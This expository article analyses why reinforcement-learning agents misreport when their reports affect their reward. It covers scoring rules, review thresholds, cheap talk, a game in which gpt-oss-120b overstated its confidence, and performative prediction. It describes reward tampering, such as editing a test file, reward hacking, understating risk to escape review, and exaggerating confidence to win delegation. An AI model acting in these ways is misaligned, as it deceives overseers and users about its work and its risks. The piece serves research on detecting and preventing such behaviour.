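# Misreporting by reinforcement-learning agents whose reports affect their reward

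## Reports, beliefs and rewards in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent misreports when it states something other than what it believes. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. Developers use the method on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such agents now carry out long tasks that nobody watches step by step, so the people who depend on the work often have to ask the agent whether the task succeeded, how likely the result is to be wrong, or whether the agent broke a rule. When the answer affects the reward, training can push the agent towards an answer it does not believe, because that answer earns more reward.

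A coding agent is asked to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. It submits the code with a stated chance that the code is faulty, meaning that the function returns a wrong count for at least one pair of dates covered by the specification. A handful of automatic tests check the function's results against known answers for a few pairs of dates. The developers use the stated chance to decide whether a person should read the code before release. The agent believes the chance of a fault is *p* and reports it as *q*. If *p* = 30% and *q* = 5%, the agent has kept its code from a reviewer who would probably have wanted to read it.

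### Policy, reward and expected return

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In each situation *s*, it assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*; θ) to each available action *a*, where θ is the program's adjustable numbers (parameters). *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a paper on how reinforcement learning affects stated probabilities, applies this definition to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), so a finished answer is a long sequence of actions.

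The return, *R*, is the sum of the rewards over one complete attempt. A coding agent may receive a single reward at the end, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, which is then the return. The same policy can get different returns on different attempts because it samples tokens randomly. Training therefore aims to maximize the average return, written as the expected return *J*(θ) = E[*R*].

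Policy-gradient methods raise this average in small steps. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that increases the expected return fastest: θ ← θ + α∇*J*(θ), where α sets the size of the step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) names REINFORCE as the most basic method of this family. REINFORCE samples a complete attempt and subtracts a baseline *b*, commonly an average return for comparable attempts, from its return *R*. The difference, *A* = *R* − *b*, is the advantage. The update makes the actions in that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Later methods such as proximal policy optimization limit how far one update can move the policy but keep the same basic idea.

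### A report is an action

When an agent writes code and then reports that "the chance of a fault is 5%", both the code and the report consist of tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the gradient for a whole attempt as a sum of the gradients for its individual tokens. That sum does not distinguish the tokens that do the work from the tokens that describe it.

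In an invented example, an agent has finished a program and can report a risk of either 5% or 30%. It currently gives each report half the time. Submissions with the low report earn 0.9 on average and those with the high report earn 0.5, because a high stated risk sends the program to a reviewer who may reject it. The overall average is 0.7, so the low report has an advantage of +0.2 and the high report has an advantage of −0.2. If *u* is the probability of the low report, the derivative of the expected return with respect to that report's log-odds is *u*(1 − *u*)(0.9 − 0.5), which is 0.1 here. One gradient step of size 1 raises *u* from 50% to about 52.5%, and further steps move it towards 100%.

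That expression does not contain the belief *p*. Whether the program is actually faulty matters only if it affects the two average rewards. Designers can make the rewards depend on it, for instance with a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasts so that reporting one's actual belief earns the most on average, provided nothing else depends on the forecast. Without such a dependence, the update favours the low report equally whether or not the agent believes it.

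When a report has no influence on the reward, some low reports will happen to accompany good code and others bad code, so the resulting pushes toward and away from low reports cancel on average, though not necessarily exactly in a finite training run. Because the same parameters produce both the code and the report, training aimed at the code can also shift the reports as a side effect.

### Misreporting, underreporting and honest error

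A report is an agent's statement about the world, its work or its conduct, treated as an action that training can change. A belief is the probability that the agent acts on or internally represents, as far as an experiment can measure it separately from the report. An agent misreports when its report differs from its belief, and underreports when it states less of some quantity than it believes there is.

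A description of a misreport should always name the quantity misreported, because the direction of the error depends on it. The coding agent that believes the risk of a fault is 30% but reports 5% understates the risk by 25 percentage points. The same error overstates its confidence that the code works, as 95% instead of 70%. An agent that believes the risk is 30% but reports 60%, perhaps because the training process doesn't penalize failures it warned about, overstates the risk and understates its confidence. The same applies to yes-or-no reports, where an agent that falsely denies having edited a file underreports its misconduct and overreports its compliance.

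A wrong report is often honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes inaccuracy from lying by comparing a model's statement, its belief and the truth. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Misreporting, as defined here, does not require that intent. It also includes withholding true information, whereas the benchmark measures only explicit falsehoods. For example, a coding agent that has to list the known faults in its program underreports them if it omits one, even if every sentence it writes is true.

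Suppose that 30% of the programs the coding agent marks as 5% risks turn out to be faulty. The reports are badly calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities do not match the frequencies. If the agent believes the risk is 5%, it is mistaken but not misreporting. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes beliefs that are miscalibrated in good faith from stated probabilities that fail to reflect what governs the agent's decisions. Comparing reports with outcomes cannot show which of the two has occurred. The reports may also be noisy. An agent that believes the risk is 30% may state 22% on one attempt and 41% on the next, with no tendency toward reports that earn more reward.

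Misreporting is strategic when it occurs because it raises expected reward. It doesn't require conscious intent, as the arithmetic of the two reports shows. The natural test is to hold the task fixed, change the reward for each report, and check whether the report changes while the belief stays the same. But training that rewards low stated risk might also lower the agent's belief about the risk, so that it comes to act as if faults were rare. Its reports would then be wrong because of the reward, but they would match its belief.

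### Measuring a belief apart from the report

All of this assumes that an agent has beliefs. Some researchers doubt that a language model does, arguing that it only predicts sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it, since tracking what is true may help a model predict text. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) consider the word "belief" useful if an observer can predict a model's responses to many different prompts from a single inferred number. This sense of belief is enough for an experiment on misreporting, but the experimenter needs a way to infer the number without relying on the report under suspicion.

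Experimenters can tell the agent the correct answer, such as a probability, before asking for its report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) did this with human participants in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They stated the odds that a red urn rather than a blue one would be selected, asked for the chance of red, and classed any answer that differed from the stated odds as a false report. The same method works for software. The honesty test in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the adviser the true state, a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff that improves if the listener acts on a somewhat higher number. For the coding agent, an experimenter could draw programs from a pool in which 30% are faulty and tell the agent that percentage.

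However, someone who is told a probability may not believe it. Danz and colleagues say in a footnote that their labels do not assume every participant understood the stated odds as the true likelihood. An agent that has read the program may have good reason to think the probability is not 30%. The method also fails for code that the agent has just written, where it would be most useful, because nobody knows the true probability of a fault.

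**Betting and acting.** A person who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the dollar, and that it is unclear why the model would care about it. Inferring beliefs from decisions within the task avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a review costs *c* and a released fault costs *L*. An agent that minimises expected cost asks for a review when *p*, its probability that the code has a fault, exceeds *c*/*L*. If it asks for a review when *c*/*L* is 10% or 20% but releases the code when *c*/*L* is 40% or 50%, its belief lies between 20% and 40%, whatever it reported. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers beliefs from such switch points, which requires that the agent's choices switch only once as *c*/*L* rises.

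It also requires the agent to weigh faults against delay as instructed. An agent that skips the review may expect no fault, or it may strongly prefer to avoid delay. Yamin and colleagues therefore avoid assuming any particular preferences. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations and apply two tests. First, once the stated probability is known, the decision should give no further information about the outcome. Second, as the stated probability rises, the choices should shift in a consistent direction. A coding agent that reports a 5% chance of a fault for every program, yet asks for reviews mainly of the ones that prove faulty, fails the first test. But the tests can miss consistent understatement, which a reward might produce. An agent that always reports one sixth of its belief passes both, because its reports still rank the programs correctly and some set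 of preferences will fit its choices.

Smolin and Wilder pool more evidence by giving a model 16 prompts about each case, including direct questions, bets and decisions, and treating each response as a noisy reading of one hidden belief. This reduces the effect of noise, but their main statistical model fixes the scale of the hidden belief by assuming that stated probabilities centre on it, so a uniform understatement would also lower the estimate.

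An easier variant is to ask again when the answer seems to have no consequences. Ren and colleagues ask each question neutrally three times and treat the consistent answer as the belief. The neutral answer is still a report, and training may have changed it along with the others.

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the coding agent writes that its handling of leap years is probably wrong and then reports 5%, a reader can see the discrepancy. But the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the visibility of reasoning from its faithfulness, and adds that a provider's summary of the reasoning may drop the hedges that show doubt. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues,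 2026) uses "performative" for reasoning that still reads as deliberation after the model has internally settled on an answer. Like the report, the chain of thought consists of tokens the model generates, so a reward that changes the report can also change the reasoning before it.

**Classifiers on internal states.** A probe is a small separate model that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a language model's activations, the numbers computed inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A probe does not depend on the agent's words, but it needs labelled training examples, and Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels bring in outside information. The probe may also learn the wrong property. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes for truth may track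 coherence or likelihood instead.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example of how the truth can be confused with the rewarded answer. A model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) in its prompt and is rewarded for telling the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one. With rivals they differ, and a low score for truth may only mean that the probe was detecting the rewarded answer. Even a probe that recovers the true bit may only be detecting a copy of the prompt, so Jayabahu does not claim that the set-up establishes a distinct belief.

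An agent's activations can contain information that doesn't affect anything the agent does. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish what a probe can recover from what influences the output, and test for influence by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Use of the information is also one of the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

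### Tampering with the tests, and satisfying weak ones

The developers want a function that counts correctly for all dates, and they use the coding agent's tests as a proxy for that goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. The two can differ in more than one way.

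The agent could open the test file and change the expected answers to match whatever its function returns. The tests would then pass, and the observed reward would be 1. This is reward tampering, in which the agent changes the reward process itself, or the information that process receives, instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues treat these as two separate formal types of tampering.

Now suppose the agent leaves the file alone. The tests cover five pairs of dates, none of them in a leap year, and the agent writes a function that handles those five pairs and little else. The observed reward is again 1. The tests worked as built, but they rewarded something other than what was intended, so the objective is misspecified. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in a video game, where a boat-racing agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the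 course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and never needed to finish the race.

Reward hacking covers both cases, because in each the agent obtains high observed reward without meeting the intended objective. Researchers use the term and draw its boundaries differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, lists code fitted to the visible tests separately from changes to the tests or to the program that runs them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting a poorly constrained environment, and calls the boundary fuzzy. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as reward hacking, even when the submitted code is correct, but does not count reading the file. A rate of reward hacking therefore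 depends on whether the researchers judged the agent's action or its result.

The distinction also affects which question would expose the problem. If the agent that edited the file is asked "Did you change the tests?" and answers truthfully, it will admit the edit. The agent that fitted its code to five pairs of dates can truthfully say no. It would need to be asked for *q*, its stated chance of a fault, which an honest agent aware of the shortcut would put close to 100%.

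## How a payoff on the report moves it away from the belief

The coding agent's stated chance of a fault, *q*, helps the developers only if it tracks the agent's belief, *p*. To encourage this, they can wait until they learn whether the program was faulty, then reward the agent if its report was close to the outcome. Such rewards work when the report affects what the agent gains or loses only through its accuracy. They fail when the report also affects the agent's reward in some other way, as it usually does, because people mostly ask for a risk estimate when they intend to act on it.

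### Paying for accuracy

Let *y* be 1 if the program is faulty and 0 if it is not. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, gives the agent a penalty of (*q* − *y*)² for reporting *q*. An agent with belief *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The report affects only the first term, (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the agent believes the risk is 0.30, it expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.30 and 0.25 for reporting 0.10.

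The quadratic rule is therefore a proper scoring rule. It is also strictly proper, meaning that every report other than the agent's true belief has a lower expected score (Boutilier, 2011, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*). Some natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. If the developers set the penalty to the distance between *q* and *y* instead of its square, an agent whose belief is 0.30 has an expected penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so it does best to report 0.

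Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a truthful agent's expected score, plotted against its belief, forms a bowl-shaped curve. If the agent reports *q*, its expected score is the height, at its true belief, of the line tangent to the curve at *q*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at *q*, so the agent's expected score is highest when it reports its true belief. The more sharply the curve bends, the more expected score the agent loses by a misreport of a given size.

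Reward in training depends on what actually happens, so the *p* that affects it is, strictly, the frequency of faults among programs that look alike to the agent. That frequency equals the agent's belief if the belief is calibrated, which the calculations below assume.

### Adding a stake

Suppose the agent also loses reward for stating a high risk, perhaps because raters mark down work that arrives with a warning. Let *L* now stand for the weight on the accuracy score and *c* for the charge per unit of stated risk. The agent's expected payoff is

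*U*(*q*) = −*L*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] − *cq*.

Its derivative, −2*L*(*q* − *p*) − *c*, is zero at

*q* = *p* − *c*/(2*L*).

When this formula gives a negative number, the best report is 0. With *p* = 0.30, *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, the best report is 0.10. The agent gives up 0.04 in accuracy and saves 0.08 in charges. If *c* is 0.6 or more, it reports no risk.

Even a very small charge lowers the report below the belief. Moving the report from 0.30 to 0.29 increases the accuracy loss by 0.0001 and, at *c* = 0.4, reduces the charge by 0.004. Near the true belief, the accuracy loss grows with the square of the understatement, while the reduction in the charge grows in proportion to it, so a small enough understatement always increases the agent's reward. Doubling *L* halves the understatement of risk but does not remove it.

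A negative *c* means that the agent earns reward for stating risk, as it might if training excused failures that the agent warned about. With *c* = −0.4, the agent that believes the risk is 0.30 overstates it as 0.50.

Without an accuracy score, *L* is 0 and the payoff is −*cq*. For any positive *c*, the best report is then 0 whether the agent believes the risk is 0.01 or 0.99, so the report carries no information about the program.

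Other proper rules give different amounts of distortion. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to what happened. With the same weight and charge, an agent that believes 0.30 reports about 0.23. The report never reaches 0, because a fault would then bring an unlimited penalty. A weight of 1 means different things under the two rules, so comparing 0.23 with the quadratic rule's 0.10 does not show that one rule is better. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives the general formula for small stakes, in which the report moves by roughly the slope of the extra payoff divided by the curvature of the score. For the quadratic rule with a constant charge, this is *c*/(2*L*) at every belief.

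A reader who knows *c* and *L* can undo this kind of shift. If every report is 0.20 too low, the reader adds 0.20. The correction fails at the boundary, where a report of 0 could come from any belief between 0 and 0.20.

### A threshold for review

Developers rarely penalize an agent in proportion to the risk it reports. More often they set a threshold and act on every report that reaches it. Suppose a stated risk of 0.2 or more sends the program to a reviewer, and the review reduces the agent's reward by 0.04, perhaps through delay. There is no other penalty for stated risk, and *L* = 1.

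An agent that believes the risk is below 0.2 has no reason to misreport. An agent that believes it is 0.3 loses 0.04 to the review if it reports 0.3, but only about (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 in accuracy if it reports just under 0.2, so it gives the lower report. Every agent with a belief *p* between 0.2 and 0.4 also reports just under 0.2, because (*p* − 0.2)² is less than 0.04 in that range. Above 0.4, the accuracy loss would exceed 0.04, so agents report truthfully again.

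The best reports under the different payoffs, all with *L* = 1, are as follows.

| Belief | Charge, *c* = 0.4 | Payment for stated risk, *c* = −0.4 | Review at 0.2, costing 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | just under 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Many of the stated risks fall just below 0.2, and none fall between 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent's beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the programs whose reports were moved below 0.2 are faulty 30% of the time. A reader who knows the payoffs can correct that average, but can't tell a program that the agent gave a 21% chance of a fault from one that it gave 39%, because the agent reports the same number for both. The reviewer never sees the programs that the agent believed had a risk between 0.2 and 0.4, which the bar was supposed to catch.

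The developers can still make good decisions if they account for the distortion when they set the bar. If they want to review programs with a risk above 0.4, a bar at 0.2 selects exactly those. Lovén and Tarkoma prove a general version of this for agents that report a chance of success and gain from approval. In their running example, the principal wants to approve agents whose chance of success is above 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 in units of accuracy. Approving only reports of 0.7 or more achieves this, because agents between 0.4 and 0.7 gain by reporting 0.7 and agents below 0.4 do not.

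Lowering the threshold for review has limits. For the coding agent, catching every risk above 0.2 would mean releasing only programs with a stated risk of exactly 0. If a review reduced the agent's reward by 0.09 instead of 0.04, even that would fail, because an agent that believes the risk is 0.3 or less would then report 0. The reports also remain wrong for anyone who uses them for another purpose, such as estimating how many faulty programs have been released.

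Lovén and Tarkoma also show that a principal who wants to separate good cases from bad ones cannot avoid creating the distortion. An approval rule under which the chance of approval rises linearly with the report inflates reports smoothly, but it cannot produce a sharp cut between cases to approve and cases to refuse. The best rule is therefore never linear, and it makes some agents misreport, as long as the prize is not too large for the accuracy score to restrain. Detecting an inflation of size Δ from outcomes takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ², so a distortion half as large takes about four times as many observations to find.

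### Forecasters and the decisions they inform

Economists and computer scientists studied this conflict long before anyone studied it in language models. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast chance of rain is low and in a private banquet hall if it is high. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. The forecaster is also rewarded by an accuracy score, but only the score gives the forecaster a reason to report the chance of rain they believe. If the score uses the quadratic rule with a weight of 1, the mayor books the hall once the forecast reaches 0.5, and the kickback is worth 0.04, then a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5 will report 0.5.

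Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster compensation that depends on the report and the outcome, designed so that the compensation and the forecaster's private stake together form a proper scoring rule. In the review example, the developers could add 0.04 to the agent's reward whenever a review takes place. This offsets the reward the agent loses from the review, so truthful reporting is optimal again.

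Compensating the agent requires knowing the stake. If a review reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 and the compensation is 0.04, the agent still loses 0.01, and agents that believe the risk is between 0.2 and 0.3 report a risk below the bar. If the review reduces the reward by only 0.03, the agent gains 0.01, and agents that believe the risk is between 0.1 and 0.2 exaggerate it to get the review. Boutilier proves that when the decision-maker knows the stake only within bounds, the incentive to misreport, the size of the misreport and the harm to the decision are bounded accordingly. These bounds are tighter if the score curves most sharply near the points where the decision changes. Lovén and Tarkoma consider cases where compensation is impossible, for example because the training pipeline has already fixed the score and the only remaining choice is whether to approve the action.

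A different problem arises even when forecasters do not care which decision follows. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a principal who asks an expert how likely each of several actions is to succeed, then takes the one with the highest stated chance. Boutilier points out that their experts have no direct interest in the choice. But the principal observes only the outcome of the action taken, so the forecast determines which part of it is scored.

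Suppose the coding agent has written two drafts and believes that draft A is correct with probability 0.6 and draft B with probability 0.1. The developers release the draft with the higher reported probability and use the quadratic rule to score the agent's report on that draft. If the agent reports truthfully, they release A, and the agent expects to lose 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, they release B, and it expects to lose only 0.09. Draft B is probably wrong, but the agent expects a smaller loss because it is more certain about B than about A. The false report on A adds no loss because the developers never find out whether A was correct.

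Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats forecasts of success and failure alike, gives good incentives when the principal always takes the action with the highest stated chance of success. They construct an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but they show that in a market with several forecasters, an agent can always benefit from exaggerating.

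Randomizing the decision can fix the scoring. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Chen and colleagues (2014) with showing that strictly proper decision making requires completely mixed decision rules, which give every action some chance of being selected regardless of the forecasts. The developers could release the higher-rated draft 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, then divide the agent's accuracy score for the released draft by the probability of releasing that draft. The agent's expected score is then the sum of its accuracy scores for both drafts, whichever it ranks higher, so it has no reason to misreport on either. The drawback is that the developers sometimes release a draft they think is worse. If the agent also prefers one draft to be released, it can still raise that draft's chance of release from 10% to 90% by ranking it higher, so it again has an incentive to misreport.

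*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated several agents that each held part of the information needed to choose an action. The agents learned the task from the scores their probability reports received under strictly proper decision scoring rules.

All these results assume that the forecast cannot change the probability of success once the decision is fixed. Forecasts that alter the outcomes they describe create a separate incentive.

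### Reports that nobody scores

Often the developers never learn whether the program was faulty, or learn too late to reward accuracy. The agent's report is then what economists call cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the listener cannot verify. With *L* = 0, the earlier calculation gave the same report at every belief, but it assumed a fixed penalty on the reported number. A listener who knows the agent's interests will discount what it says, which can leave room for some honest communication.

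Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarizes it as showing that messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry no information.

Suppose the risk of a fault is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The developers want their estimate to match the risk, but the agent wants their estimate to be 0.1 too low. Exact reports are not stable, because if the developers believed them, the agent would subtract 0.1 every time, and the developers would learn to add it back. But a coarse report can be stable. Suppose the agent reports "low" for risks up to 0.7 and "high" for risks above 0.7. The developers then use the average of the reported range as their estimate, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When the risk is exactly 0.7, the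 agent wants an estimate of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the agent wanted the estimate to be 0.25 too low, the boundary would have to be at 1, so the agent would always report "low".

The listener may also be another program. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates failures in teams of language-model agents. In one of them, an agent with private information distorts what it passes on to raise its own payoff, and the agents further along act on the distorted account.

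### The Confidence Game

An agent that nobody scores might still report honestly if it deals with the same user repeatedly, since it could lose future work if caught exaggerating. Arghal and colleagues model this with a user who faces a series of tasks. The user can do each task alone, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. The agent collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

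In the version used in the experiments, the user gains 1.00 from a completed task, loses 0.50 in effort by doing it and pays a fee of 0.10 to delegate it, so delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. Each task is either easy for the agent, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. The agent observes which type it has and reports either high or low confidence. A more able agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a less able one.

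The user is uncertain whether the agent is able and whether it is honest. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. The user updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and in each round makes the choice that is best for that round alone. The user sees whether the agent succeeded only after delegating, so an agent that is turned away has no failure on record.

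Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side can gain by departing from. Suppose every agent were honest and the user knew it. A high report would then always mean an easy task, and easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could report high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, and the user would blame bad luck. The agent would lose nothing by exaggerating, so it would not stay honest. In the final round the agent has no reputation left to protect, so a strategic agent reports high confidence whenever that gets it hired.

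In the first round, a strategic agent overstates its confidence by an amount that depends on how much it can exaggerate without ruining its reputation. In this analysis, the user delegates after a high report but not after a low one, and trusts the agent enough to do so even when every strategic agent exaggerates.

If that trust would survive a failure, the agent reports high confidence on every hard task. If the trust would survive a success but not a failure, the agent weighs today's fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one. It exaggerates on every hard task if today's fee is worth more to it than 0.85 times the next fee. If today's fee is worth less than that, the agent still exaggerates on some hard tasks, because if nobody exaggerated, the user would again read failures as bad luck and keep trusting the agent. How often it exaggerates depends on how honest and able the user thinks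 it is, but greater trust raises the rate in some cases and lowers it in others.

In a third case, even a success would leave the user too suspicious to delegate again. The agent then exaggerates on all hard tasks only if today's fee is worth more than the next one. Otherwise, it exaggerates on some of them. A user who reaches the final round with too little trust in the agent does not delegate, whatever the agent reports.

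Understating confidence, by reporting low confidence on an easy task, is harder to sustain. If the user delegates only after high reports, the agent loses the fee and gains nothing. Understating can benefit the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Because honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, the user can read reports this way only if they believe strategic agents outnumber honest ones. If the user thinks 30% of agents are honest, strategic agents must report high confidence on hard tasks at least 43 percentage points more often than on easy ones. At 50%, the difference must be 100 points, which Arghal and colleagues show cannot happen in any equilibrium. This limit does not depend on the fee, the effort or the value of the task.

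These results cover two rounds and depend on some technical restrictions on which equilibria are considered. They also depend on the user being short-sighted, because a user who planned ahead might delegate just to test the agent.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then used prompting alone to put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position. The prompt explained the payoffs, described the user, told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", and instructed it to choose the report that maximized its total payoff. It also said that a strategic agent's report need not match its true probability. None of the reported experiments trains a model on the game, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on the same payoffs would produce the same reports.

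The prompt gave the model its chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, so ignorance cannot explain a false report. The experiment covered 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, with 20 attempts at each kind of task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks with a 0.15 chance of success and on 98% of those with a 0.85 chance. Almost all of its false reports therefore overstated its confidence.

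The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In settings where the equilibrium strategy is to report high confidence on every hard task, it did so on about 72% of them. This was partly because it misjudged the payoffs, which the prompt asked it to estimate before reporting. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's estimates implied only a 68% chance of delegation. When its reputation was secure, it still expected to earn less than half the next fee. When its own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

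The rate of high confidence on hard tasks depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions. The main figure is the lowest of these, 56%. In a sixth version, which did not explain the user's aims, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent says the opposite of the truth, so it reported low confidence on easy tasks to get hired. Arghal and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the vague prompt and exclude that version's rates.

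A further experiment used multiple-choice mathematics questions and had the model estimate its own chance of being right. The model answered each question once outside the game and once inside it, giving 1,088 pairs of answers. Inside the game, its average stated confidence rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, more because accuracy fell than because confidence rose, and the experiment does not explain the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Answers given with a confidence of 0.90 or more were correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. The comparison uses the model's answer outside the game to measure its belief, although that answer is also a report.

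To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated how a user would fare at the measured reporting rates. An honest agent benefits this user because delegating an easy task yields 0.75 on average after the fee, compared with 0.50 for doing it alone. Delegating a hard task yields only 0.05, so one hard task reported as easy cancels the gain from nearly two honest delegations. A user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have provided. The loss would be 85% under the prompt that produced the most exaggeration.

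A user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerates would still suffer 71% of the 68% loss. Such a user can discount high reports but cannot tell which of them come from easy tasks. The same problem arises with programs bunched just under a review threshold. A user who also judges correctly how many agents are honest and able can recover the other 29% of the loss.

The calculation involved no real users, and it assumes that strategic agents claim high confidence on every task in the second round, where about two thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. The 68% is an average over mixtures of honest and strategic agents. If every agent were strategic, the user who trusts the reports would do better without any agent unless at least 64% of agents were of the more able kind.

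## Reports that change the events they predict

An agent can gain by misreporting even when it earns reward only for accuracy and has no stake in the decisions that follow. This happens when people respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a lender's model of credit risk, which can stop working once customers change their finances to suit it. An agent whose forecasts influence outcomes can improve its score by predicting better or by making the outcome easier to predict.

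### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose an agent publishes a forecast *q* of the chance of a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. A high forecast frightens depositors, so the true chance of a run is *f*(*q*) = 0.1 + 0.5*q*. The agent knows this formula, and its reward is the quadratic score, which is proper when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

A fixed point is a report that equals the probability of the event once the agent has made the report. Here the fixed point is 0.2, the solution to *q* = 0.1 + 0.5*q*. If the agent reports 0.6, the chance of a run rises only to 0.4, so the forecast is too high.

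The expected loss from a report is (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), the earlier formula with *f* in place of the fixed belief *p*. With *f* = 0.1 + 0.5*q*, this simplifies to 0.1 + 0.3*q*. The expected loss is 0.16 at the fixed point, *q* = 0.2, and 0.10 at *q* = 0. The agent therefore minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0, even though it correctly predicts that the chance of a run would then be 0.1.

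The term *f*(1 − *f*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and an agent without influence cannot change it. Moving the report from 0.2 to 0 raises the error term, (*q* − *f*)², from 0 to 0.01 but lowers *f*(1 − *f*) from 0.16 to 0.09.

The low forecast also happens to make this bank safer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose depositors react differently, giving fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, the agent earns the most by reporting 1 for that bank, which makes the chance of a run about 95%. An honest report of 0.1 would keep a run unlikely but earn less.

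A report can also reduce the risk it describes. Suppose the coding agent believes there is a 0.30 chance that its program is faulty, and it reports a risk of *q*. The developers review the program with probability *q*, and the reviewer repairs any fault. The chance that the released program is faulty is then 0.3(1 − *q*). A report of about 0.23 would match the resulting chance of a fault, but a report of about 0.28 earns the highest expected reward and lowers the actual chance to about 0.22. The agent overstates the risk because more reviewing makes the outcome easier to predict.

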